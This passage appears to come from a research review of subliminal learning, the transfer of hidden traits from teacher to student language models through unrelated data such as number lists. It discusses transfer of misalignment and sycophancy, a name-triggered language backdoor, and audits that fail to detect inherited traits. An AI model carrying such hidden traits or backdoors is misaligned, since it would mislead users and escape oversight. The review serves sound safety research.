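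Liu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift during training. They tracked the student's position along one trait coordinate and added a penalty whenever it left a narrow range around its starting value. In Qwen, the penalty reduced owl answers from 30.7% to 1.7% and whale answers from 48.1% to 0.3%. When the teacher was misaligned, harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%. The student learned the number task about as well as it did without the penalty.

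This is good evidence that the drift matters, but Liu and colleagues compute the coordinate from the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of probe answers, so it is not a direction in the residual stream. The penalty therefore acts on any internal change that affects those probabilities, however many directions the change involves. In the same space of probabilities, the three largest components retained 72.5–90.3% of the contrast between biased and neutral prompts, so the contrast is low-dimensional but not necessarily one-dimensional.

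### Starting from a steered teacher

When a system prompt gives the teacher its bias, nobody knows in advance which vector the student should learn. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt avoid this problem by biasing the teacher with a vector instead. They freeze the model and train a single vector to make it produce a target, such as "owl" or the phrase "AI is superior to humans". They then add the vector at almost every layer while the teacher writes lists of numbers, and fine-tune a student on those lists.

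Steering the teacher worked better than giving it a system prompt. Across nine animals, prompted teachers passed on a clear preference in only one of four models, Qwen2.5-7B, while steered teachers did so in all four. The students' activations also shifted along the steering vector, whether the prompts were about animals, numbers or unrelated topics such as how to defrost a freezer. When the researchers began steering the teacher at a later layer, the largest shift in the student moved to later layers too. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, the student's activations generally shifted the opposite way.

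Morgulis and Hewitt then tried to recover the vector from the numbers. They froze the original model's weights and trained one new vector to predict the steered lists. They did not use the target phrase in this training, yet the new vector was similar to the original. For the nine animals in Qwen, the cosine between the two ranged from 0.49 for tigers to 0.84 for penguins. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Adding the recovered vector to the model often made it state the bias openly, even in reply to a question like "Who are you?"

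Recovery varied more for whole phrases. In Qwen, the cosine was 0.97 for the phrase about AI superiority but only 0.16 for one about the world ending. The students rarely produced the phrases, although their activations shifted about as much as they did for animals. A vector can therefore pass to a student almost intact and barely affect its answers, as Blank and colleagues found with random vectors.

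These experiments show that number lists can carry one vector quite precisely. They can't show that an ordinary subliminal teacher uses only one, because the researchers put in a single vector themselves. The researchers failed to recover a vector from the lists of a teacher with a system prompt, though they describe these attempts as preliminary. The failure has at least two possible explanations. Their method assumes that the same vector is present across a continuous band of layers, but a system prompt may shift each layer in a different direction. The prompt's signal may also have been too weak to detect, since prompted teachers generally transfer less.

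### Thirty traits at once

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compare steering and token entanglement on the same data. They take 30 related traits, such as 30 favourite colours, and train one student for each. They then measure how far each student's probability has risen for all 30 answers, including the 29 that its teacher did not favour. For a teacher with trait *z* and an answer *z*′, the entry in their table is

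SL(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions *q* of ln [*p*(*z*′ | *q*) in the student of *z* ÷ *p*(*z*′ | *q*) in the reference model]

This gives 900 entries, which they try to predict without training any student. For the steering score, they add the vector for teacher trait *z* to the reference model at 0.3 of its strength and record how much each answer gains. For the entanglement score, they find the ten numbers that most favour an answer when the model's prompt expresses love for a number. They then calculate how much those numbers reveal about whether a teacher has trait *z*.

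Across 12 settings in Qwen2.5-7B, covering colours, cities, animals and trees, the steering score's correlation with actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The entanglement score's correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.44. Another measure based on the numbers did much better than the entanglement score, at 0.28 to 0.72. It compares how two teachers shift the probabilities of *all* the numbers, not only those specially linked to the trait. So the numbers contain information about which traits will transfer, but most of it is not in the few numbers that the entanglement hypothesis identifies.

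The entanglement score was at a disadvantage in some of these settings because Qwen splits a two-digit number into two tokens. The score improved when the researchers replaced the numbers with single-token symbols, but it still did worse than the steering score.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation between pairs of traits that a straight-line fit would capture, which is 12% to 66%. Neither these percentages nor the 0.81 correlation measures how much of the transfer steering explains. Suppose students of cat, dog and owl teachers gain 60, 30 and 10 percentage points, while the vectors alone produce gains of 6, 3 and 1. The correlation is perfect, yet each vector reproduces only a tenth of the effect. Conversely, if all three students gained about 40 points and the vectors reproduced the whole gain, small random differences could bring the correlation close to zero. The same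 limitation applies to the correlation of 0.752 over 16 animals.

Zhao and Zhong's correlations don't measure how much of a single trait's effect one vector explains. Before calculating them, they subtract the average of each row and each column, which removes any rise that all the answers share. They also steer with a separate vector at each of Qwen's 28 layers, so even a perfect correlation would not show that one layer is enough. They call their evidence correlational. The relevant evidence for the share of a trait's effect still comes from experiments that add or remove the vector. In Blank and colleagues' main experiment, removing the vector leaves up to half of the behaviour, and with the fine-tuned teacher it leaves less than a fifth.

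Measuring only the teacher's own trait can also miss larger gains in other answers. Zhao and Zhong ranked the answers by how much they gained in each of 900 combinations of teacher and setting across five models. In 75.3% of the combinations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. In 56.4%, a closely related answer did, such as a colour of similar hue, so a teacher that loves emerald can raise "green" more than "emerald".

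A student of a teacher biased towards vermilion gave "red" a log-probability 10.9 higher than a control student did, and "scarlet" 6.2 higher, but "vermilion" only 0.16 higher. Of the probability that it gave to the 30 colours, 83% went to scarlet, 17% to red and about 0.001% to vermilion. Researchers who counted only "vermilion" answers would have concluded that the transfer had failed. They would also have rejected a vector that pushed the model towards scarlet as an explanation, even if it matched what the student had learned.

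## When does behaviour transfer although the standard searches find nothing?

The steering-vector account is best supported for animal preferences that a system prompt gives to Qwen2.5-7B, the cases Blank and colleagues studied most closely. In other experiments, a behaviour has transferred even though a search of the vocabulary, or a search for a single vector, found little or nothing. The main examples are a bias towards one answer letter, animal preferences in Gemma and Llama students, agreement with false claims, and new skills such as computing an arbitrary function. The researchers did not all run the same tests, so the failure to find a mechanism means something different in each case.

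### A preference for an answer letter

A model that answers multiple-choice questions may favour one letter, such as C, whatever the question. This bias isn't tied to any topic, because the answer labelled C changes from question to question. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested whether a student model can pick up such a bias from data that show no sign of it. The researchers ran behavioural, mechanistic and steering tests on eight instruction-tuned models.

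The bias transferred in seven of the eight models, with shifts in the share of answers with the target letter ranging from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. A shift of 0.2 points is two answers in a thousand, which leaves very little behaviour to explain with a steering test.

The researchers examined Qwen2.5-7B in most detail and found support for every explanation they tried. Masking the divergence tokens reduced the shift fourfold, to within noise. Token entanglement predicted which letters would transfer most strongly. The bias also lay along a direction in the residual stream of the late layers, which the researchers could use to steer the model. Qwen2.5-7B is therefore not an example of a missing mechanism, though it is less clear how much of the shift each explanation accounts for. Multiple-choice questions usually have only four or five letters, so a prediction about letters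 rests on few cases. Steering along the direction may also push the model towards C more or less strongly than training did.

When the researchers repeated the steering analysis on the other models, they found five distinct mechanistic regimes. Some models might spread the bias over several directions, but simpler explanations are possible. The direction might be at a different layer, or the bias might be too weak to measure in a model whose answers hardly changed. With eight models and five regimes, at least two regimes must describe a single model each, so they may be specific to one model or one training run.

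Phi-3-medium, by contrast, has a clean, controllable representation of the bias, but the bias does not appear in the letters it chooses. One possible explanation is that the bias is too weak to change the answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the correct letter has a logit of 8 and C has a logit of 1. If the bias adds 2 to the logit of C, a researcher could detect the change in the activations and turn it up or down. But the probability of C would only rise from about 0.1% to 0.7%, and the model would still answer correctly.

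The paper concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot certify that a distilled model is free of inherited biases. Finding a steerable direction in a student also does not prove that the direction causes the student's biased behaviour, since Phi-3-medium has such a direction but does not show the behaviour.

### Students that match the trait vector at no layer

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe compared students of two kinds of teacher. The prompted teachers had a system prompt that professed love for an animal. For the steered teachers, the researchers replaced this prompt with a steering vector added to the model's activations. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers used these lists to fine-tune students built on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

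The vector for an animal came from a simple request for information. With *h* as the residual stream at the start of the model's reply, the vector for cats was

*v*(cat) = *h*("Tell me about cat") − average over 55 animals of *h*("Tell me about [animal]")

The researchers computed it at layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama. Subtracting the average removes what all the animal prompts share and leaves what is specific to cats.

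Both kinds of student came to prefer the teacher's animal. The researchers ran each student on 512 lists written by the unbiased model, averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the residual stream at each layer, and took the cosine between this average change and the animal's vector. For the student of the steered cat teacher, the cosine peaked sharply at exactly the layer where the researchers had steered the teacher. For the student of the prompted cat teacher, there was no such peak, only a slight similarity just before the unembedding. Yet this student had picked up the preference at least about as strongly as the other.

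Hadley and Gultepe also applied the unembedding to these average changes to see which tokens the changes favoured. The steered students' changes favoured words for the right animal, such as "Cats" and "CAT". The prompted students' changes mostly favoured words with no clear connection to the trait, such as "loneliness" and "infants" for a student that should have liked dogs. The prompted cat student in Gemma was a partial exception, since its top tokens included "adorable", "foxes" and "fox".

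In a second test, the researchers froze the original model, added a single vector that started at zero, and trained only this vector to predict a teacher's lists, so they did not need to have the right vector in advance. With lists from a steered teacher, the trained vector produced a stronger preference than full LoRA training did, but with lists from a prompted teacher it produced no reliable preference.

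The loss gradients showed the same contrast between steered and prompted data. For steered data, the average gradient pointed partly along the animal's vector, and steering with this gradient could produce a moderate preference in Gemma. The researchers found no comparable signal in the gradients or activations for prompted data.

Hadley and Gultepe's explanation is that a system prompt changes the attention patterns and the activations at every layer, so a student that imitates a prompted teacher has much more to copy than one vector, and one vector may not be a good enough approximation. This would be a form of distributed encoding. Their evidence that arbitrary connections in the weights help carry the trait is less exact than it looked, because the paper reports that noise strengthened the transfer by factors of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, while the abstract on the ICML website gives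 2.7 and 1.8.

### Did they look for the wrong vector?

These results seem to contradict Blank and colleagues, who found that students of prompted teachers do learn a vector close to the teacher's. But the two groups compared their students with different vectors. Blank and colleagues measured how the system prompt changes the model when it is about to write numbers, whereas Hadley and Gultepe measured how the model changes when it is about to give information about cats.

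These changes may have little in common. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional toy space, the topic of cats is the direction (1, 0), and the system prompt about loving cats shifts a model along (0.1, 0.995) while it writes numbers. If a student copied this shift perfectly, its change would have a cosine of only 0.1 with the cat direction. Hadley and Gultepe would see no match, even though a single vector explained everything the student had learned. This problem does not arise for the steered students, because their comparison uses the vector that the researchers added to the teacher.

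The vector trained on prompted data was tested without a reference vector, so the choice of reference vector cannot explain why it failed. However, training favours whichever vector best predicts the numbers, which for a steered teacher should be close to the vector the researchers added. A system prompt may alter the numbers in many ways unrelated to the preference, so the single vector that best predicts them may not be the one that makes a model like cats. LoRA changes many weights, so it can learn both the preference and the unrelated changes. The researchers also trained the vector at only one layer of each model, the layer where they steered the other teachers. Another layer might have worked better for a system prompt.

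A more direct test would use the average change that Hadley and Gultepe had already measured in their prompted students. Adding this change to the original model would show whether it can produce the preference, and resetting it in the student would show whether the preference depends on it. Blank and colleagues ran both tests on their own students, but Hadley and Gultepe report neither. Until someone runs these tests on the prompted students, Hadley and Gultepe's results are good evidence that a prompted student does not carry the simple "cat" vector, but weaker evidence that it carries no single vector.

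The evidence is also limited. Hadley and Gultepe generally used only eight animals per set-up, and the results varied a lot between animals. They did not test token entanglement on their students. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that animal preferences transfer without token entanglement, but in separate experiments.

### Agreement with false claims

Madl searched the vocabulary much more thoroughly, for a trait that is harder to reduce to a favourite word. The trait was sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's factual claim whether or not it is true. A model that simply says "yes" more often could look sycophantic, so Madl used a measure that cancels this out:

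transfer = (change in agreement with false claims) − (change in agreement with true claims)

Agreement is the log-probability of replies that agree with the user minus the log-probability of replies that correct the user, and each change is relative to the original model. A general tendency to say "yes" raises both log-probabilities equally, so the change in agreement is zero.

Madl fine-tuned a Gemma 3 1B teacher to agree with claims and to answer other questions neutrally. On false claims outside the training data, the teacher's agreement rose from −5.2 to +15.2. The student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on another set of claims. The loss excluded words that express agreement or correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

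Over three runs, the student acquired an average of 0.63 of the teacher's effect (range 0.60 to 0.67). On neutral factual prompts, the average probability of words of agreement was only 0.06. When Madl left these words in the loss, transfer rose to 0.77, but their probability on the neutral prompts rose to 0.96. The student trained with these words left out of the loss therefore seems to have learned the conditional behaviour rather than a habit of saying "yes". Madl found the same effect when measuring whether the student affirmed the specific false detail in a claim.

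Madl calls this masked transfer and does not present it as transfer through unrelated data, because the training prompts still contain factual claims. For the same reason, it is not quite subliminal learning as Cloud and colleagues described it.

To test for token entanglement, Madl also hid the closest neighbours of the hidden words from the loss. Transfer fell only from 0.63 to 0.59, whereas hiding the neighbours had almost eliminated the transfer of a single favourite word. In a broader test, Madl hid up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted whether a reply agreed with the user, along with their neighbours, and the behaviour still transferred. Token entanglement is therefore a poor explanation for this trait.

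### Swapping the body and the output head

Madl then split the network into the output head (the unembedding matrix) and the body (everything else). Training only the body gave a transfer of 0.66. Training only the head gave 0.08, or 0.21 when Madl kept training until the loss matched that of the body-only run.

A head-only student might do badly just because one matrix has less capacity to learn, so Madl also exchanged parts between models that had already finished training. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so Madl first separated these two roles and kept the original version for reading tokens in. This allows two hybrids:

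- **Student body, original head.** This model kept essentially all of the student's sycophancy.
- **Original body, student head.** This model had essentially none.

The result was the same in Qwen2.5-3B. As a check, Madl wrote a favourite word directly into another model's head. The swap then gave the opposite result: the preference followed the head. The method can therefore detect a trait that the head carries.

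However, the swap doesn't distinguish sycophancy from simpler traits. When a student picked up a favourite word through ordinary masked training, that preference also stayed with the body. Only the experiment with hidden neighbours separates the two. The swap also locates a trait only very coarsely, because the body contains every layer of the network. A trait "in the body" could be a single direction at one layer or a small change in every layer.

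Madl repeated the training experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and with a teacher that disagreed with users regardless of the truth. Across the combinations of model and behaviour, students acquired 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect, and training the body always worked much better than training the head. When a separate language model judged whether the students' free-form replies agreed with the user, students with a trained body kept 0.57 of the teacher's sycophancy in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 in Gemma 3 4B, while students with only a trained head kept none. The judge could not be used for the contrarian students because it did not distinguish contradiction from a polite refusal to take sides. The main results also rest on only about 20 held-out facts.

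The four audits that Madl tried, some before training and some on the finished student, also failed to identify the sycophancy. One indicated that something about the student was unusual, but not what it was or how to remove it.

The closest test to a single-direction probe used weights instead of activations. Madl treated the teacher's entire weight change as one direction in the space of all the body's weights, and removed the student's movement along it. Between 80% and 88% of the transfer survived. Shrinking the student's whole weight change by an equal amount left almost all of the transfer intact, so the teacher's direction matters more than a typical one. But it accounts for only a minority of the transfer, and Madl has not identified what accounts for the rest.

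This doesn't rule out a steering vector. The student could reach the same activations through quite different weight changes. Removing the teacher's weight direction would then do little, even if a single direction in the activations controlled the behaviour. Madl did not try to induce or remove sycophancy with a vector in the activations. The finding that one direction explains 99.5% of the changes in token scores applies only to favourite words.

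### Skills that a vector reproduces only on familiar inputs

In *Beyond Owls*, published in October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues chose traits that a model was unlikely to have already. Their main task was to predict the output of a tiny neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. Since its weights are random, no text on the internet describes the function.

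The researchers trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher on 50,000 worked examples. The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. The researchers removed text containing digits or task-related words, then trained a student on the rest to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, excluding task-related tokens.

They scored the predictions with

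*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the correct answers and their mean)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the mean answer scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the function's non-linear structure. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled words scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

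The researchers then tried to reproduce the skill in the original model with one vector, which they trained directly on the correct answers. They added it at a single layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They tried every layer and chose layer 14. The vector did as well as the student on new inputs of the familiar kind, but clearly worse when the inputs changed.

| Input (*R*²) | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
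|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Whole numbers written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

A constant vector is the same for every input, but it can change how later layers use the numbers in the prompt because those layers process the vector and the numbers together. The vector's 2,048 adjustable entries were enough to match the student on familiar inputs.

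Letter counting gave a similar result. The original model counted a given letter in a list of words correctly 27.3% of the time. A student trained on the answers that a teacher good at counting gave to unrelated requests reached 59.8%, while the best steering vector reached 48.8%. When the correct answer was between 11 and 15, outside the range in the teacher's training data, the student was right 11.1% of the time, and steering with the vector never produced the right answer.

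Dubiński and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can transfer more than a steering vector can reproduce. Their results support this for the kind of vector they tested, but the gap has at least two possible explanations. The student's skill may depend on changes at several layers or token positions. LoRA affects every token, so the student can process the numbers differently from the moment they appear in the prompt, while the vector acts only at the end. Alternatively, the vector may have overfitted during its 16 training passes on whole-number examples, learning shortcuts that work only for such inputs. The student never saw an example of the task, so it had less chance to learn these shortcuts. Testing a vector that acts on all tokens, or one trained on more varied inputs, would help distinguish these explanations.

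Equal scores on familiar inputs don't show that the vector and the student work in the same way, because two predictors can both have an *R*² of about 0.38 and make different mistakes. The researchers built their vector from the correct answers, not from the student's activations, so the experiment shows what one vector can do but not whether the student uses one. They did not add the student's own average change to the original model or reset it in the student.

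The main result and the comparison with the vector both come only from the random network on which the student did best, out of three. With the other two networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly worse than a linear formula.

### A language switch triggered by names

The same researchers also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers wrote lists of numbers, and three students learned to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on about 90,000 of these lists.

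On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the prompts with male names or no names. The rate for female names varied from 15.0% to 38.8% between students, and it was 20.2% for female names that were not in the teachers' training data. These models used LoRA only on the attention weights, but when LoRA was extended to the feed-forward weights at the same rank, the rate never exceeded 1%.

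Another version of the experiment shows that a constant vector can carry a conditional rule. The teacher in that version was the original model with one steering vector added at layer 10, only at the last token of the prompt. A student trained on 4.5 million of the teacher's number lists, without access to the teacher's probabilities, answered in French for 8.5% of prompts with female names at the end of training, down from 17.0% two checkpoints earlier. It never answered in French when the name was male or absent.

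A single trait direction can produce a conditional trait, but only if the vector interacts with something that the model already represents. As a toy example, suppose a later layer computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1.5), where *a* is 1 if the vector is present and *b* is 1 if the prompt contains a female name. The result is 0.5 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If this output makes the model switch to French, the vector has no effect without a female name.

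We cannot infer from this result how the first three students encode the rule, because their teachers learned it through LoRA and the researchers did not try to reproduce or remove the students' behaviour with a vector.

### Which cases meet the definition?

To count as transfer without a located mechanism, a case must have resisted both standard searches.

| Case | Token entanglement tested? | Single-vector steering tested? | Partial location |
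|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*) | Yes, and it predicts the strongest letters in Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, with success in Qwen2.5-7B and five regimes overall | Late-layer direction in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Animals, prompted teachers (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*) | No | Yes, with no match to the topic vector and no success from a trained vector | None |
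| Sycophancy (Madl) | Yes, with little effect | No | Network body |
| Random network (*Beyond Owls*) | No | Yes, with success on familiar inputs only | None in the student |
| Letter counting (*Beyond Owls*) | No | Yes, with partial success | None in the student |
| French backdoor (*Beyond Owls*) | No | Not on the students | One vector is enough in a teacher |

None of these cases clearly meets the definition. The answer-letter bias does not meet it in Qwen2.5-7B because both searches found something. One of the other models might qualify, but the five regimes do not establish this for any particular model. The sycophancy case lacks a steering test.

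The animal preferences in Gemma and Llama are close to a case where behaviour transfers but the standard searches find nothing. If the earlier evidence against entanglement also holds for these student models, the only question left is whether the researchers looked for the right vector at the right layer.

The random network is also a strong candidate, although nobody tested it for entanglement. In its simple form, entanglement raises the scores of the same tokens whatever the input. That could teach a student to answer with numbers or to favour common answers, but not to give different answers to different inputs, so this form can't explain an *R*² of 0.38. The student's advantage over the vector on unfamiliar inputs, such as half-integers (0.29 against 0.11), remains unexplained. If resetting the student's own average change removed this advantage, a single direction would again be the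 best explanation.

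## Could the missing mechanism be a fault of measurement?

A search for a mechanism can fail because the trait barely transferred or because the researchers tested the wrong vector. Distributed encoding becomes a serious explanation only when both are unlikely.

### How many answers a small shift requires

In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, the shifts towards one answer letter ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. Suppose that an unbiased model chooses C in 25% of its answers, and that a researcher puts *n* questions to the student and another *n* to the control student. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a shift that does not exist (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If all the answers are independent, each model must give about

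*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ *d*²

answers, where *d* is the shift, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. A shift of 10 points (*d* = 0.1) requires about 290 answers per model, or about 330 if we allow for the greater variance at 35%. A shift of 0.2 points requires about 735,000, because detecting a shift 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many answers.

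Asking both models the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because only those on which exactly one model chooses C give information about the shift. If the student switches to C on 1.2% of the questions and away from C on 1.0%, about 43,000 questions are enough to detect the difference of 0.2 percentage points. If it switches to C on 0.2% and never away from it, about 3,900 are enough.

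Sampling many answers to each question adds less information when those answers are correlated. With 50 questions, 100 answers to each, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question, the 5,000 answers provide only about as much information as 460 independent ones. Reading the model's probability for C directly is often better, because it removes the sampling noise and leaves only the differences between questions.

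Asking each student more questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Blank and colleagues trained six Qwen students on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. The 95% confidence interval for their average share of cat answers ran from 49.0% to 86.4%, which implies a standard deviation between students of about 18 points. Letter biases may vary much less, but even with a standard deviation of 1 point, a researcher would need about 390 students and as many control students to detect a shift of 0.2 points reliably. The students should also learn from separately generated datasets, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the numbers explained most of the variation in transfer, while the training seed explained much less.

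Testing many models or letters also raises the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests eight models at the 5% level and the bias transfers in none of them, there is a 34% chance of at least one false positive. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the required number of answers by about 60% for eight tests and doubles it for 32 tests (four letters in each of eight models). Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce positive results in seven of eight models, but a shift of 0.2 points in one model could easily be noise.

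### Comparing every student on every trait

Training on numbers can change a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher. To separate such changes from transfer, one independent researcher proposed training a student for each of several traits and testing every student on all of them. The results form a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each student and a column for each trait. In this invented example, the entries are changes in percentage points relative to the reference model:

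| Student's teacher | "Cat" answers | "Dog" answers | "Owl" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cats | +12 | +20 | 0 |
| Loves dogs | +2 | +30 | 0 |
| Loves owls | +2 | +20 | +10 |

The student of the dog-loving teacher names dogs 30 points more often, but 20 of those points also appear in the other two students. The method therefore fits the model

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *r*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *γ* (only if *i* = *j*) + noise

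where *y*ᵢⱼ is the change in trait *j* for student *i*, *μ* is the overall level, *r*ᵢ is the tendency of student *i* to gain on everything, and *c*ⱼ is the tendency of trait *j* to rise in every student. The last term, *γ*, measures the extra gain in the teacher's own trait. In a complete table, it equals the average on the diagonal minus the average elsewhere, which here is 17.3 − 7.3 = 10 points.

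The researcher tried this on Pythia-410M with three topics (business, politics and entertainment), using steered teachers to choose between pairs of ordinary answers. The estimate of *γ* was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. In a second experiment, the researcher paired teachers and students from five versions of Pythia with different random starting weights. Two of the five versions accounted for most of the transfer, which an average would have hidden. Students did not consistently learn best from a teacher with the same starting weights.

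The method works best when the traits are unrelated. If a teacher with a preference for vermilion mainly makes its student output "red", *γ* can be close to zero even though something did transfer. In Zhao and Zhong's table of 30 traits, related traits formed consistent clusters, even though the gain in the teacher's own trait varied a lot.

### A reproduction in open-weight models

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through a service that is no longer available, so later work has had to use other models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on models with downloadable weights, using ten animals, a matched control student and five training runs for each trait. The results for Qwen2.5-7B broadly confirmed the original ones.

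The researchers then added preferences for actors and politicians, a third model, Ministral 8B, and a task in which the teacher continues chess openings instead of number sequences. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Transfer was weaker through chess moves than through numbers, and almost nothing transferred to Ministral through either.

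Qwen students whose teachers were biased toward elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did, the opposite of the expected effect. The share of valid answers also fell in the animal experiments, from about 99% before training to about half after training on a biased teacher's numbers. It stayed at about 99% after control training.

All five runs for a trait used the same 10,000 examples, so the confidence intervals don't account for variation between datasets. The researchers also trained their students at LoRA rank 8 with a learning rate of 0.0002, which may not suit Ministral. *Subliminal Steering* similarly notes that its experiments may not have found the right training settings for models that seemed resistant to transfer.

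### When the evaluation misses the trait

The change in Qwen's answers suggests that a student can pick up a trait but still fail the usual test for it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that many of their students replied "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. This might explain the negative results for elephants, dogs and tigers, because a student that often gives its own name names any animal less often.

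Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also giving the student unrelated prompts, such as "Tell me a short story", and counting how often the teacher's animal appears. As a third measure, they supply the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and check how probable that animal is as the next word. This probability often rises before the animal appears in sampled answers.

The delay is partly due to how models choose words. By default, Qwen samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 80%. If it gives "dog" a probability of 60%, "panda" 25% and "cat" 10%, it never answers "cat". Fine-tuning could have raised "cat" from 1% to 10%, and a researcher who counted answers would still see no increase in "cat".

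Measuring a preference by matching words can also be misleading. Nief and colleagues report that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose "wolverine", which does not count as "wolf", and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees.

The wording around a question also affects how much of a trait appears in testing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the transfer of animal preferences through eight new kinds of training data. In two of them, the students learned from step-by-step reasoning and showed little of the preference on the standard questions. They showed more of it when the researchers added a suffix that matched the reasoning format.

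The system prompt can have an even larger effect. Nief and colleagues trained students at rank 128 on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. With the same prompt in the evaluation, the students named owls in 13.5% of answers. Moving that text to the start of the user's message raised the rate to 57.9%. At rank 8, changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in the prompt for both training and evaluation raised wolf answers from 20.8% to 65.6% but reduced cat answers from 39.0% to 0.7%. A failure to transfer under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a trait or a model.

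### How a search misses a real direction

A weak tool can fail to detect the signal even when a trait has clearly transferred. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from neutral ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect separation scores 1, yet students trained on the panda lists came to prefer pandas.

Steering tests have more ways to fail, because the researcher must choose a layer, a token position and a strength as well as a vector. A vector added after the layers that act on it has no effect, and intermediate layers may cancel one added too early. No single layer suits every trait. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that early layers are critical for animal preferences, while the letter bias in Qwen lies along a direction in late layers.

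Blank and colleagues used different settings for different tests of the same trait. To bias Qwen's number lists, they added the teacher vector from layer 23 at that same layer, at three times its original length. To reproduce the student's preference, they added the student vector from layer 10 at every layer, at 0.6 times its length. When the training data was code, they added the student vector only at layer 23, at seven times its length. A researcher who tried one layer and one strength could have missed some of these effects. Adding a vector at low strength may leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, and adding it at very high strength can make the model incoherent.

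The choice of token matters because, as Nief and colleagues found, the LoRA corrections have most of their effect at tokens that appear in both training and testing, such as the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt. When they trained and tested students with an empty system prompt, the only shared tokens were the markers that separate conversation turns. Switching on the LoRA corrections at these markers alone restored the preference. The preference did not transfer to students trained and tested without any markers.

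Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation at "Qwen" by 4 units along the trait direction and leaves the activations at the other 39 tokens of the prompt unchanged. The average movement over all 40 tokens is only 0.1, which noise could easily hide. If the researcher measures the student with a different system prompt, there may be no movement.

Using the wrong reference vector can also cause a measurement to miss a direction, as may have happened with the "cat" vector in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

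### The dispute over LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because transfer followed an inverted U as the rank increased and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank and set *α* equal to *r*, so the factor *α*/*r* in the LoRA formula was always 1. With this scaling, low ranks need a higher learning rate than high ranks.

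Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U, but it disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher biased towards cats, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Much of the remaining difference depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different lists, models trained at every tested rank picked up the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned models. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was much less effective for high ranks. Plain SGD also worked with 100,000 different lists, so its earlier failures may have been due to too little data.

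The researchers attribute these results to regularisation, meaning constraints that favour simpler solutions. A low rank is one such constraint. An L2 penalty, which shrinks the weight changes after every step, is another. With 10,000 lists, the penalty raised the share of cat answers in a rank-128 student from 0% to 78%.

These experiments are good evidence that the inverted U came from using the same learning rate at every rank. They are less informative about ordinary training, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer among those that left the student coherent. The researchers also tried choosing it by how well the student predicted new lists, which is closer to normal practice. With this method, transfer of the cat and dolphin preferences still fell as the rank rose, but the owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank.

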